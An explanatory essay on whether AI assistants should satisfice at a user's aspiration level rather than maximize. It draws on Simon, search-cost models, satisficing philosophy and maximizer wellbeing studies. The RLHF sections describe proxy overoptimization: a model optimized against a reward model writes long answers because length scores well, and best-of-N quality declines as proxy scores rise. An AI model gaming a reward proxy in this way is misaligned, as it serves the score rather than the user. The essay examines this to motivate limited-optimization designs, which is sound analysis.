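# Should AI assistants stop at what the user finds good enough, instead of maximizing the user's preferences?

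## What it means for an assistant to stop at good enough

Satisficing means examining options until one meets a standard, then taking it. Maximizing means trying to find or bring about the best option on some scale. AI assistants search, compare and increasingly act on a user's behalf, so the way they choose can determine which flat someone visits or which draft of a letter they read. The usual methods of building assistants push them towards maximizing. One proposal is that they should instead work out what standard the user would accept and stop when an option meets it.

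### Simon's distinction

The idea of stopping at good enough comes from Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that a chooser knows the alternatives, can rank every outcome and calculates which alternative leads to the best one. Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. His simplest model instead divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A man selling his house might consider $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory. Simon borrowed the term "aspiration level" from psychology for this boundary, the standard at which a person counts an option as good enough. When alternatives come up one at a time, the chooser takes the first that reaches it. The word "satisficing" followed in a 1956 paper,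 and Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture defines it as ending the search once an alternative meets the aspiration level.

Simon considered the objection that the seller would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, and he gave several answers. Offers for a house often arrive in sequence, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller may never get to choose between the two prices. The two-class scale can also be a fair approximation when each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Sometimes no single scale exists. A person comparing jobs cares about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and may have no fixed rate for trading one against another. That person can still set a separate aspiration level for each and look for a job that meets them all.

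Stopping at good enough can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. In the two positions he tried, looking for a "good" move instead of the "best" one cut the lines worth examining to fewer than a hundred.

A careful maximizer also stops searching when more searching is not worth the effort. But as the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) points out in *Rationality within Reason*, the maximizer must estimate how likely a better option is and how much better it would be, while a satisficer need only compare the option in hand with the aspiration level. He also notes that a satisficer can set that level extravagantly high, and that satisficing gives no reason to take the worse of two options already available. For example, a seller who has simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000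 and prefers the larger cannot justify taking the smaller by calling it satisfactory, because the larger offer is satisfactory too.

### A search for a flat

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a flat. The assistant gives each flat a score from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly over that range. The user would accept an 80. One flat in five scores at least that much, so an assistant that takes the first such flat looks at 5 on average. Its score is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 100, so the expected score is 90. If the assistant instead examines 50 flats, ten times as many, and takes the best, the expected score is 100 × 50/51, or about 98, which is eight points higher.

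An assistant that stops at the first flat scoring at least *t* looks at 100/(100 − *t*) flats on average, and the expected score of the flat it picks is (100 + *t*)/2. If it instead looks at *N* flats and picks the best, the expected score is 100*N*/(*N* + 1).

| Rule | Flats examined, on average | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 5 | 83 |
| First flat scoring at least 80 | 5 | 90 |
| First flat scoring at least 90 | 10 | 95 |
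| First flat scoring at least 96 | 25 | 98 |
| Best of 50 | 50 | 98 |

A threshold can improve the result without lengthening the search. With an average of five looks, it yields a score of 90, compared with 83 for the best of a fixed sample of five, because the assistant can stop early when it finds a good option and keep looking when it hasn't. A threshold of 96 matches the best of 50 with half as many looks. An assistant that maximizes while accounting for the effort of searching could also use a threshold. It would set it at the reservation value, the score at which the expected gain from one more look only just justifies the effort. A satisficing assistant instead takes its threshold from the user's aspiration level.

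The even spread of scores is less artificial than it looks, because any continuous score spreads evenly once it is converted into a percentile. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) does this for language models that write several answers and keep one, by replacing each answer's score with the share of new answers that would score lower. Converted the same way, a flat at 80 is better than 80% of the market. But the eight points between 90 and 98 then measure only a difference in rank, not how much that difference matters to the person living in the flat.

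### How assistants come to maximize

Nobody can write down a formula for what makes an answer good for a given user, so developers train a substitute. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number *r*, in such a way that the difference between two numbers predicts which answer people will prefer:

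P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>).

Equal scores mean that people are expected to split evenly between two answers, and a much higher score for answer A means that nearly everyone is expected to pick A. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores on average. A penalty usually keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, which limits how much the scores can rise. But no score counts as enough, because for the same distance from the earlier behaviour, a higher score is always better.

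An assistant can also maximize after training, when it answers. In best-of-N sampling, which Jacobson and colleagues call widely used, the language model writes *N* answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This is like the search through 50 flats, but with drafts. A shopping or housing assistant does the same when it sorts listings by a ranking score and returns the top one.

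The reward or ranking number is a proxy score, the assistant's imperfect estimate of how good an option is for the user. It can go wrong in ordinary ways. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a reward model may learn that length predicts preference, and a language model optimized to score well may then write long answers whether or not the length helps.

A reward model trained on comparisons learns which of two answers is better, but not whether either is acceptable. It predicts people's choices from the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change its predictions. Rho and Lee (2025) show in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that best-of-*N* can therefore return the least bad of many poor answers. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that passed as acceptable more than doubled as *N* rose from 1 to 32. They propose letting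 the people who compare answers reject all of them. A score of zero then marks the boundary of the acceptable, and the assistant can stop once an answer scores above zero. Reward models can learn what is good enough, but the usual comparison data don't include this information.

Some products already work partly by thresholds. Google's *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026) describes search agents that can help a user find an apartment. The user lists all of their exact requirements, and the agent scans continuously and notifies them when listings meet those requirements. 9to5Google (2026) reported in June that the agents were reaching subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. A list of requirements is close to Simon's set of separate aspiration levels, but the agent keeps scanning after it finds a match and leaves the user to decide when to stop.

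### The proposal and its three grounds

Under the proposal, the assistant estimates the user's aspiration level and uses the estimate as a threshold. It examines options until it finds one whose proxy score meets the threshold, then presents or takes that option and stops. It searches further only if the user asks.

Much depends on how well the assistant estimates the user's threshold. If the assistant works with 80 and the true level is 85, one in four of the flats it stops at will fall short. If the true level is 60, the assistant only searches longer than necessary, looking at five flats on average instead of two and a half. A threshold that no option can reach is worse. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that, for a simple learning rule built around an aspiration level, exploration does not settle when the level is too high. An assistant therefore needs a way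 to lower the threshold or to report that nothing suitable has turned up.

Options may also arrive in batches, as when a housing site returns twenty listings at once. Simon allowed for this by having his seller consider the highest offer when several arrive together. An assistant that finds an 82 and a 95 on the same page should likewise give the user the 95. The proposal limits further searching, but it doesn't allow the assistant to ignore what it has already found.

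*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses "satisficing alignment" to mean maximizing one main objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. This is like looking for the cheapest flat with at least two bedrooms. Under the proposal considered here, the assistant would also stop at good enough on the main objective.

The simplest reason to build an assistant that stops at good enough is that the user may want it to. Someone who asks for a decent flat near work has not asked for the best flat in the city, and an assistant that spends a week looking for the best has misread the request. This argument needs evidence that people's aspiration levels are real preferences, and that people do not stop merely because searching tires them. Simon's theory cannot supply that evidence, because he derived satisficing from the limits on what a person can know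 and compute. He treated how to act within those limits as a separate question from how to extend them, and an assistant extends them. Schmidtz's defence of satisficing has a similar gap when applied to assistants. He argues that settling for a satisfactory house makes sense because house-hunting competes with a person's other goals for time and energy, but there is much less competition when a machine does the hunting.

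Stopping at good enough might also be better for the user, whatever the user wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that a person's preferences may conflict with what would make them flourish. Someone could want the best flat, get it, and be less content than a neighbour who took the first decent one. Whether this happens is a psychological question. Answering it requires evidence of how people feel after they have chosen, and some way to tell whether pursuing the best caused the feeling. Asking people what they want from an assistant won't provide that evidence.

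The safety argument concerns the proxy score. Suppose one listing in fifty is a fraud, written so that it outscores every real flat. An assistant that examines 50 listings and takes the best will pick a fraud whenever the 50 include one, which happens 64% of the time. An assistant that takes the first listing scoring at least 80 picks a fraud about 9% of the time. Stopping early reduces the risk, but it remains higher than the 2% risk of picking a listing at random.

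Language models show a similar pattern. For best-of-N sampling, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a curve from earlier work by Gao and colleagues. With its constants merged, true quality changes with the number of samples roughly as

*a*√(log *N*) − *b* log *N*.

The first term dominates when *N* is small and the second when *N* is large, so quality rises, peaks where √(log *N*) = *a*/2*b*, and then declines while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers have proposed several designs that limit optimization to avoid this kind of failure. The aspiration-based agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) aim to bring an expected total into a target range, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions.

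Any one of these arguments could succeed even if the other two failed. A user who wants the best flat, and would be happier living in it, still has reason to distrust a long search guided by a faulty score. A flawless score would remove that worry but would not settle what users want or what is good for them. The arguments also have different implications when the user says "keep looking". If the case for stopping rests on the user's wishes, the assistant should continue, because the wishes have changed or the estimate of them was wrong. If it rests on wellbeing, the assistant has some reason to advise against more searching, and its designers must decide how hard it should press. But the request does not make the next fifty scores more reliable. A safety limit must be based on the errors in the proxy score, and it may be lower than the user's aspiration level.

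## Whether people stop early by preference or because searching is costly

A user who settles for a flat scoring 80 may want nothing better, or may be tired of looking. If people stop only because looking is tiresome, an assistant that makes looking almost effortless removes their reason to stop. In *Two Views of Satisficing* (2004), the philosopher Michael Slote attributes a general form of this view to many economists and philosophers, who hold that settling for less than the best makes sense only when maximizing is impossible or when settling serves some larger maximizing aim. On their view, people who satisfice are still maximizing, once the effort of searching is counted.

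### How search costs set a threshold

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out how a maximizer should search when searching is costly. He imagines Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each holding a reward of unknown size. She pays to open each box, may open as many as she likes, and keeps only the largest reward she finds. Each box has a reservation value, which depends only on its own cost and range of possible rewards (*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, 2023). Pandora's best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

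In the search for a flat all the boxes are alike, so a single number is enough. Suppose the best flat so far scores *r*, and one more look costs *c*, measured in points of score. A cost of 2 means that the user would give up two points to avoid one look. A new flat with score *X* helps only if *X* is above *r*, and then it helps by *X* − *r*. The average gain from looking again is therefore E[max(*X* − *r*, 0)]. This gain shrinks as *r* rises, and the reservation value is the score at which it has shrunk to the cost:

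*c* = E[max(*X* − *r*, 0)].

Below that score another look is worthwhile, and above it the searcher should stop. The best score found so far never falls, so a look that isn't worthwhile now won't become worthwhile later. The searcher therefore only needs to consider one look at a time.

When scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a new flat beats *r* with probability (100 − *r*)/100, and a flat that beats it does so by (100 − *r*)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives

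*c* = (100 − *r*)²/200, or *r* = 100 − √(200*c*).

When each look deducts 2 points, the reservation value is 80 and the search averages five looks. If an assistant reduces the deduction to 0.02 points, the reservation value rises to 98 and the search averages fifty looks.

Two users have both been searching for a flat by hand, losing 2 points for each one they look at. Both stop at a flat that scores 80, one because looking further would lose too many points and the other because an 80 is what they want. They behave identically until an assistant takes over the search.

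| User | Cost per look | Threshold | Looks, on average | Expected score | Score less search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either user, by hand | 2 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Cost-driven, with assistant | 0.02 | 98 | 50 | 99 | 98 |
| Own standard, with assistant | 0.02 | 80 | 5 | 90 | 89.9 |

If an assistant copied the old threshold of 80, the first user would lose about eight points, while the second would get what they asked for. *We Are Optimizers*, which argues that satisficing is a modest form of optimizing, points out that the difference lies in a person's unseen deliberation. Examples of people stopping early therefore can't show whether they prefer to stop or are avoiding the effort of searching further. Making the search easier or harder can show this, at least in principle, because only the first user's threshold should change.

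Some people may gain nothing from a flat scoring above 80, and the maximizing view can easily account for them. The right score for such a person stops rising at 80, so a maximizer using that score would stop there even if looking subtracted nothing. If each look subtracts 2 points, this person would settle for about 72, and if looking subtracted nothing, their threshold would rise to 80. An assistant that kept searching for a 98 for them would be maximizing the wrong score. The disagreement is about someone who agrees that the 98 would be better for them and still prefers to stop.

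### Refusing a better option

It is hard to see what such a person could object to if the assistant finds a better flat and the user does no extra work. The philosopher Philip Pettit objected to Slote in 1984 that a person who takes a good enough option over a better one has a reason to choose it, since it is good enough, but no reason to choose it *over* the better one. Michael Byron's *Satisficing and optimality* (1998), a standard statement of the critics' side, allows people to pick a lesser option as a means of getting more of some other good. This covers many everyday refusals. In an example from Metapsychology's review of *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a collection Byron edited, Kate turns down a friend's chocolates after a good meal because she has had enough. She may still be maximizing if she is watching her weight or wants to get back to work.

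Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, defends stopping with a case very close to an assistant's, in which a man is selling his house through an agent. A buyer makes a firm bid that the seller considers good enough. The agent believes the seller is away and tells the buyer that a reply may take three or four days, and the buyer is in no hurry. When the agent finds the seller at home, he urges him to wait a few days, since this bid is safe and a better one may come in. The seller accepts at once. He isn't nervous about the buyer, and he doesn't deny that more money would be good for him, but he has no interest in finding out whether he could do better. Slote thinks there is nothing irrational in that.

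Slote says a person may make a choice like this because they feel no need for more, or because they are satisfied with things as they are. He argues that lack of need can be a reason by itself, using the example that many people offered one or two free copies of the morning paper would take one, even if a second were no trouble to carry and taking it deprived nobody. If lack of need can decide that choice, he argues, it would be odd if even the smallest gain in wellbeing always outweighed it.

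The newspaper example supports less than Slote needs. A consideration can be strong enough to settle a choice between equals but too weak to outweigh a real benefit. It is also hard to imagine the second newspaper without imagining the clutter. Schmidtz similarly objects that people find the house seller reasonable because turning down a satisfactory offer is risky in real housing markets, so Slote cannot keep the intuition while stipulating that the risk has gone. For Schmidtz, satisficing has only instrumental value. It gives up the chance of something better, so it needs a justification from the rest of the person's life.

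But Schmidtz separates satisficing, a way of pursuing an end, from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants. He accepts that a person can prefer moderation for its own sake, and that this preference can justify taking the more modest of two satisfactory options. For example, a user might want a plain flat because they want a plain life. To respect that preference, an assistant would have to count plainness in a flat's favour, because it might not find a plain one if it merely stopped early.

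Slote does not think a moderate person must turn down an improvement that is already available. A seller content with $80,000 may take a firm offer of $90,000, because Slote finds it unattractive to hold out and strive for the higher sum, not to accept it. This fits the rule that an assistant holding options scored 82 and 95 should hand over the 95. His view has less clear implications for a search that has not happened yet. When an assistant does the looking, the user isn't striving for anything, so part of Slote's objection no longer applies. But in his example the seller's agent would also have done the waiting, and the seller still declined to hold out. The seller's only remaining reason is a preference to have the matter finished.

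In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker (2017) defends an account on which such a preference can be rational, and argues that critics have assumed otherwise without showing it. They assume that a better option always gives some reason to choose it, and that a person may ignore that reason only if something else counts against it. Tucker accepts the first assumption but rejects the second, because not every reason has to be outweighed before a person may ignore it. Some reasons *require* a choice unless something outweighs them, as the great pain of an operation requires a person to avoid it unless, for example, it would save their life. Other reasons may only *justify* a choice, making it sensible without making the alternatives mistaken. On Tucker's account, an improvement both justifies and requires the better choice while a person is not yet well off. Once the alternative is good enough,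 the improvement only justifies the better choice, so it is reasonable either to take the 98 or to stop at 80.

Tucker does not claim to have shown that this account is true, and concludes that there are currently no good arguments on either side. He also thinks that Slote's seller is acting on a competing reason, lack of need, and so is not satisficing in the strict sense. An assistant doesn't need to settle that question. The objection would justify overriding a user's standard only if it showed that nobody could reasonably have one, which it hasn't. But it does show that the assistant shouldn't infer a standard just because someone used to stop at 80 when searching was hard work.

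### Costs that remain after delegation

The maximizing view might also permit early stopping more often than the jump from 80 to 98 suggests, because someone still has to judge the results of a delegated search. If the user reads every listing the assistant considers, and each one takes half a point's worth of attention, the reservation value is 90 and the search takes ten looks. If the assistant shows only its final choice, the user spends that half point once, whether the search took five looks or fifty, so it doesn't affect the stopping point. An assistant's designers therefore partly determine how much attention a long search takes. A user who sees fewer of the rejected listings saves attention but is less likely to catch the assistant's mistakes.

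Regret can work in the same way. A user who sees forty-nine rejected flats may wonder about several of them, and if each adds a little regret, that regret belongs in *c* along with the effort of reading. Slote suggests, as a plausible psychological assumption, that a person bent on getting the most out of every situation suffers anxieties that a more casual person avoids, and that the extra gains may not make up for them. If this is true, part of the burden comes from caring about the best, and letting a machine search would not remove that part.

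Delay is a cost that no display of results can hide. Heckman (2021), an economist, gives a version of the stopping rule for job search in which a reward loses some of its value with each further look. If *β* is the fraction of value that survives one more look, the threshold satisfies

*r* = −*c* + *β* E[max(*X*, *r*)].

Suppose the only drawback of each look is a delay that takes 1% off the value of whatever flat the user finally gets. Then *β* is 0.99, and for evenly spread scores the threshold is about 87 and the search takes seven or eight looks on average. An assistant avoids this loss if it can read all fifty listings in a second, but not if it must wait for new flats to come onto the market.

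Stopping can also be valuable because of what a person does afterwards. Schmidtz observes that moving house is costly and that people recover the cost only by staying for a while. He also argues that at some point it becomes inappropriate to keep looking for a better job or spouse, even if a better one exists and switching would be easy, because some rewards come only to people who have committed themselves. An assistant that kept sending a newly married user promising alternatives would do harm even if searching took no effort.

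Assistants do reduce some other difficulties of maximizing. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) notes that people facing complex and unfamiliar choices often have no clear idea how good the options are likely to be. Schmidtz uses toothpaste as an example to argue that finding the best moment to stop looking would itself take a search, which may not be worth the trouble. That search may be easy for an assistant. For example, a housing assistant that has read thousands of listings can estimate the spread of scores far better than its user can. The argument that people satisfice because they lack the information to maximize therefore gets weaker as assistants improve.

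When search is entirely free, though, the maximizing rule stops giving usable advice. As *c* approaches zero, the reservation value approaches 100 and the expected number of looks grows without bound. Schmidtz discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so steadily that waiting another day is always better. Never drinking it is worse than drinking it on some day, but no particular day is best. Schmidtz answers that the immortal should set a limit, such as the end of the year, and keep to it. An assistant with nearly free search also needs some limit, and the user's aspiration level is one candidate.

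### Choices that no search can settle

All these calculations assume that one scale measures how good an option is for the user. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, asks what AI can contribute when that assumption holds and when it fails. He sets aside AI's biases and supposes that it draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, so any limits he finds apply even to a very good assistant.

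In what Villiger calls easy choices, a person could in principle rank the options by expected value. AI makes these choices faster and more accurate by finding options the person would have missed and improving their estimates of each option's outcome. Taking the best item on an assistant's shortlist can be fully rational even if the shortlist omits something better, because a sensible maximizer also weighs the gain from searching further. Villiger acknowledges that people rarely know how large that gain would be, and suggests that they learn it by varying how long they search. A viewer who keeps returning to Netflix's recommendations after long searches of its catalogue can reasonably start taking a recommendation immediately. On this account, the viewer is still a maximizer even when they take a film that is good enough.

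Hard choices are different. Villiger's example is a person deciding whether to become a physician or a philosopher. Neither career is better overall, but they aren't equally good either, so a coin toss would be inappropriate. Philosophers call such options "on a par". An assistant can't discover which career is better, because neither is, but it can help by prompting the person to reflect or by offering a consideration that they recognise and adopt as their own. The reservation rule also fails here, because it depends on how much better one option is than another, and there is no such amount for these two careers. Even when searching takes little time or effort, that gives no reason to raise the threshold from 80 to 98.

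The need to trade off incommensurable values doesn't establish that a person should take the first satisfactory option. Richardson (2004), in *Satisficing*, accepts that this need puts optimizing out of reach, but calls the insight relatively banal. An assistant that took the first satisfactory option for the would-be physician would let its search order settle a large question. Villiger proposes that AI systems learn to recognise when options differ in kind and neither dominates, so that they can flag the choice as one the person should make. An assistant that stops at a threshold would need the same ability, because when two careers both meet the threshold, it should offer the user both.

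Villiger's remaining category is the transformative choice, such as whether to become a parent. A person can learn what the outcome of such a choice is worth to them only by living through it, and they may come out of it with different values. More data about other parents can show how parenthood went for similar people, but not what it will be worth to this person or how much their present values should count against their future ones. He concludes that if the values of the options don't determine a rational choice without AI, they don't with AI either. A threshold set before the experience is no better grounded than a score, so neither stopping early nor searching longer solves the problem.

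### Where stopping early looks wrong

Stopping at good enough is sometimes a problem because too much depends on the difference between good enough and the best. Schmidtz says the stakes are crucial, because people have more reason to satisfice the less they care about that difference, and with toothpaste they care very little. The reservation formula gives the same result. If each point of score matters *w* times as much while the effort of a look, *c*, stays the same, the threshold is 100 − √(200*c*/*w*). Raising the stakes a hundredfold moves the threshold from 80 to 98, just as cutting the effort of each look to a hundredth would.

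In medicine, this can count strongly against stopping early. Suppose the first acceptable treatment an assistant finds offers an 80% chance of recovery, and with a little more reading it would find another that offers 98% and has no worse side effects. A patient who called the first one "fine" almost certainly didn't prefer a lower chance of recovery. Slote's defence doesn't apply here, because the patient needs the better treatment. Tucker's doesn't apply either, because he counts an option as good enough only if the person is well off in it, and someone who remains seriously ill is not.

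Even a thorough search does not settle which treatment to choose when treatments differ in more than their chance of success. Villiger notes that major medical decisions are often transformative. Researchers have proposed predictors that would infer an incapacitated patient's preferences from their emails and social media posts, and some suggest consulting such predictors for patients who can decide for themselves. Villiger objects that these predictors would mostly use the personal data to place the patient in a narrower group, so their output would reflect what that group tends to value. An assistant should therefore search hard for treatments and for evidence about their effects, but be wary of ranking the treatments on the patient's behalf. It also doesn't need to read all the evidence. In Villiger's example, someone wondering about a shellfish allergy can act on a selection of studies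 that put the risk at roughly 3%, without becoming an expert on how common the allergy is.

When large sums are involved, it is hard to maintain that someone needs no more money. Slote concedes that a seller can ordinarily never be sure they won't need the extra $10,000. His clearest case of someone reasonably asking for less than they could have is a fairy tale, in which the hero wishes for enough to live comfortably for life and is guaranteed never to need more, a guarantee no user has. If waiting four days gives a one-in-five chance of a bid $10,000 higher, with no risk of losing the current bid, accepting now costs the seller $2,000 on average. The seller may still prefer to be done with it. But an assistant that accepted on the seller's behalf without mentioning that figure would be treating a guess that the seller is content as permission to spend $2,000.

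A user's contentment is an even weaker reason to stop searching when other people would be harmed. Suppose an assistant is hiring a firm to strip old paint from the user's flat, and the first bid that satisfies the user would leave lead dust in the shared stairwell. A second firm would do the same job for the same price without the dust. The user can waive their own gains but not the neighbours' safety. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) examined moral theories on which an act is right if its results are good enough. Every version he formulated permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Slote had defended a moral counterpart of satisficing, arguing that ordinary morality sometimes lets people do the lesser good even when the greater would require no sacrifice from them. That may be true of gifts and favours, but it is much harder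 to accept when choosing the lesser good would poison someone.

Later versions of the theory don't justify an assistant stopping early either. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, discusses a version by Richard Yetter Chappell that limits how much willpower morality can demand but requires people to do at least as much good as their effort allows. Slater thinks it still permits gratuitously poor choices. The limit hardly matters when an assistant does the searching, because telling it to check one more contractor takes almost no willpower. It also wouldn't be enough for the assistant to set a maximum acceptable level of harm and stop at the first bid below it, since that would permit any harm under the maximum that a moment's further search could have avoided.

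When a user asks for the best, that request replaces whatever aspiration level the assistant had inferred, and the assistant should decide when to stop based on the remaining burden of searching. Even then, pursuing the last point is rarely worthwhile. If the burden of each look is equivalent to losing 0.02 points, the assistant examines about 50 flats and expects to find one that scores 99. If that burden became another hundred times smaller, it would examine about 500, and the expected score would rise by less than one point. An assistant can report that it has looked at 50, say how much it expects another 450 to add, and let the user decide whether to keep waiting.

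## What studies of maximizers and satisficers found about wellbeing

Slote assumed, without testing, that people bent on getting the most suffer anxieties that others avoid. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested a similar idea. They built a questionnaire about seeking the best and compared people's scores with how happy, regretful or depressed they said they were. Psychologists call high scorers maximizers and low scorers satisficers. But a low score doesn't show that someone follows Simon's rule, because participants in these studies didn't state an aspiration level, and a low scorer may have a demanding one.

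Schwartz and colleagues expected maximizers to feel worse than satisficers. A person who wants the best option can't be sure of having it without examining every alternative, so some doubt remains when they stop looking, and each new option adds to it. Someone who only wants an acceptable option can ignore new ones after finding it. The best option is also hard to recognise without comparing it to others. A diner can tell whether a meal is good enough by eating it, but may have to look at the other plates to judge whether it was the best on the menu.

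### A questionnaire about seeking the best

The Maximization Scale has 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Some are about standards, such as "I never settle for second best". Others are about searching, such as checking other radio stations while fairly satisfied with the current one. The rest are mostly about difficulty, such as struggling to choose a video or to find clothes one really loves. Psychologists disagree about whether difficulty belongs in a measure of maximizing, and the pooled results described below depend heavily on which scale is used. A separate five-statement scale measures regret, including whether people look back after a decision.

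In all, 1,747 people in seven samples completed the two scales. The table gives the correlation between maximizing and each of the other measures. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. A dash means the researchers reported no figure.

| Sample | People | Regret | Happiness | Depression | Optimism | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarthmore students, first group | 82 | 0.61 | −0.21 | 0.24 | −0.28 | – |
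| Swarthmore students, second group | 72 | 0.45 | −0.34 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Students in Riverside, California | 100 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.25 | – |
| Students in Vancouver | 401 | 0.39 | −0.10 | – | – | – |
| Health care workers | 752 | 0.46 | −0.28 | 0.31 | – | – |
| People at a train station | 220 | 0.50 | −0.17 | – | – | −0.30 |
| People waiting for jury duty | 120 | – | – | – | – | −0.26 |

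Each correlation has the same sign in every sample, although the happiness results for the first Swarthmore group and the Riverside students fall just short of statistical significance. Among the Riverside students, maximizing also had a correlation of −0.27 with self-rated life satisfaction. Maximizing is much more strongly correlated with regret than with happiness in every sample that has both figures.

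When Schwartz and colleagues combined the samples, maximizing had a correlation of −0.25 with happiness, 0.34 with depression and 0.52 with regret. These correlations are slightly stronger than those typically found within a single sample. The happiness correlations in the table average about −0.21 when weighted by sample size. Combining the samples also treats differences between groups, such as students and nurses, as differences between individuals.

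One way to picture the size of a correlation is to split people at the median on both measures. If scores on both follow a bell curve, the share of high maximizers who fall in the unhappier half is

1/2 + arcsin(|*r*|)/π.

With a correlation of −0.25 between maximizing and happiness, 58 of every 100 high maximizers are in the less happy half and 42 are in the happier half. If there were no correlation, they would be split evenly. For regret, where the correlation is 0.52, 67 of every 100 high maximizers are in the more regretful half.

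Regret may account for much of the link between maximizing and lower happiness. When Schwartz and colleagues controlled for regret, the coefficient linking maximizing to happiness shrank from −0.25 to −0.08, and the one linking it to depression from 0.34 to 0.19. They advised caution because regret overlaps with unhappiness and depression, and nobody had manipulated it experimentally. The maximizing and regret scales also overlap in content. The statement about fantasizing about a different life counts towards maximizing, but in the statistical analysis it was tied slightly more closely to the regret statements than to the maximizing statements it was grouped with.

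The people at the train station also filled in a perfectionism questionnaire about their personal standards, with statements such as "I demand nothing less than perfection of myself". Perfectionism had a correlation of 0.25 with maximizing, but perfectionists, unlike maximizers, were no less happy than other people. If anything, they were slightly happier.

### Purchases, anagrams and a bargaining game

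The 401 students in Vancouver also recalled a recent purchase that cost about $5 or $500. The cheaper purchases were mostly things like magazines and film rentals, and the expensive ones were often stereos, computers or clothes. Students with higher maximizing scores said they had considered more products, taken longer to decide and thought more about what might have been. They didn't spend more, and they felt less positive about what they had bought. The correlation between maximizing scores and positive feelings about the purchase was −0.16, or −0.13 after controlling for general happiness.

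Maximizing scores only weakly predicted how much students had searched. Their correlation with the number of products considered was 0.12, so they accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation between students. An assistant could therefore learn very little from a user's score about how many stereos that user would want to examine. The students were also reporting their searches from memory, which might be incomplete or coloured by how the purchase turned out.

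Schwartz and colleagues tested in a laboratory how maximizers and satisficers respond to comparison with other people. They recruited 26 students with high maximizing scores and 28 with low ones. Each student solved anagrams for 15 minutes beside someone who seemed to be another participant but worked for the researchers, and who solved either about twice as many or about half as many. Maximizers beside a faster partner lowered their rating of their own ability by 1.71 points on a seven-point scale, while those beside a slower one raised it by 0.17. Satisficers lowered their rating by 0.79 beside a faster partner and raised it by 0.14 beside a slower one. Maximizers beside a faster partner also reported more negative feelings afterwards, but there was no clear effect on positive feelings.

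The partner's speed had a statistically significant effect on maximizers but not on satisficers. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it sounds, because among students with a faster partner, maximizers and satisficers did not differ significantly in ability ratings or negative feelings. The experiment bears on how maximizers react when someone else does better, which could matter when friends compare flats. It doesn't show how a longer search affects anyone, because the students had no options to choose between.

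The last study used a bargaining game. In each round, a player received between $8 and $15 and offered part of it to an opponent, a computer that imitated the responses of earlier players. If the opponent refused, neither side got anything. In the ordinary version, a player whose offer succeeded didn't find out whether a smaller one would have worked. In the other version, the computer revealed the smallest offer the opponent would have taken, so players could see how much they had given away unnecessarily. All 84 students played ten rounds of each version and rated their satisfaction after every round.

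Maximizers were less satisfied with their results, even after the researchers controlled for whether the opponent had accepted their offer. The difference appeared mainly after successful offers, when the correlation between maximizing and satisfaction was −0.31. After refusals, it was close to zero. This fits the idea that maximizers are bothered that they might have done better.

However, maximizers were not especially dissatisfied when they could see what they had missed, as Schwartz and colleagues had predicted they would be. The correlation after successful offers was −0.30 when they could see this and −0.28 when they could not. The researchers suggest that maximizers protected themselves by bargaining harder. Maximizers offered less than half the money in 48% of the rounds with this information and 36% of the rounds without it, while satisficers became slightly more generous. This explanation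 may be right, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

### Graduates looking for jobs

These studies give little evidence on whether maximizers get better results. *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) followed students at 11 American colleges and universities through their search for a first job after graduating. In November 2001, 548 students rated 11 statements from the Maximization Scale on a nine-point scale. The researchers surveyed them again in February and in May, when many were accepting offers.

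When Iyengar and colleagues split the graduates at the median maximizing score, the maximizers' starting salaries averaged $44,515, 20% more than the satisficers' $37,085. Yet the maximizers were less satisfied with the jobs they had accepted, averaging 7.02 on a nine-point scale compared with the satisficers' 7.58. They also reported feeling more stressed, anxious and worried in all three surveys.

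The statistics for the two main results, salary and satisfaction, correspond to about 116 graduates, roughly a fifth of the 548 who started. About 70% of the original group answered in February and 56% in May, and many of those who answered had not yet accepted a job. Students who dropped out of the study had similar maximizing scores to those who stayed. But students who had finished their job search by May were more often business students, had better grades and came from wealthier families than those still looking, so the results may not apply to graduates who found the search harder.

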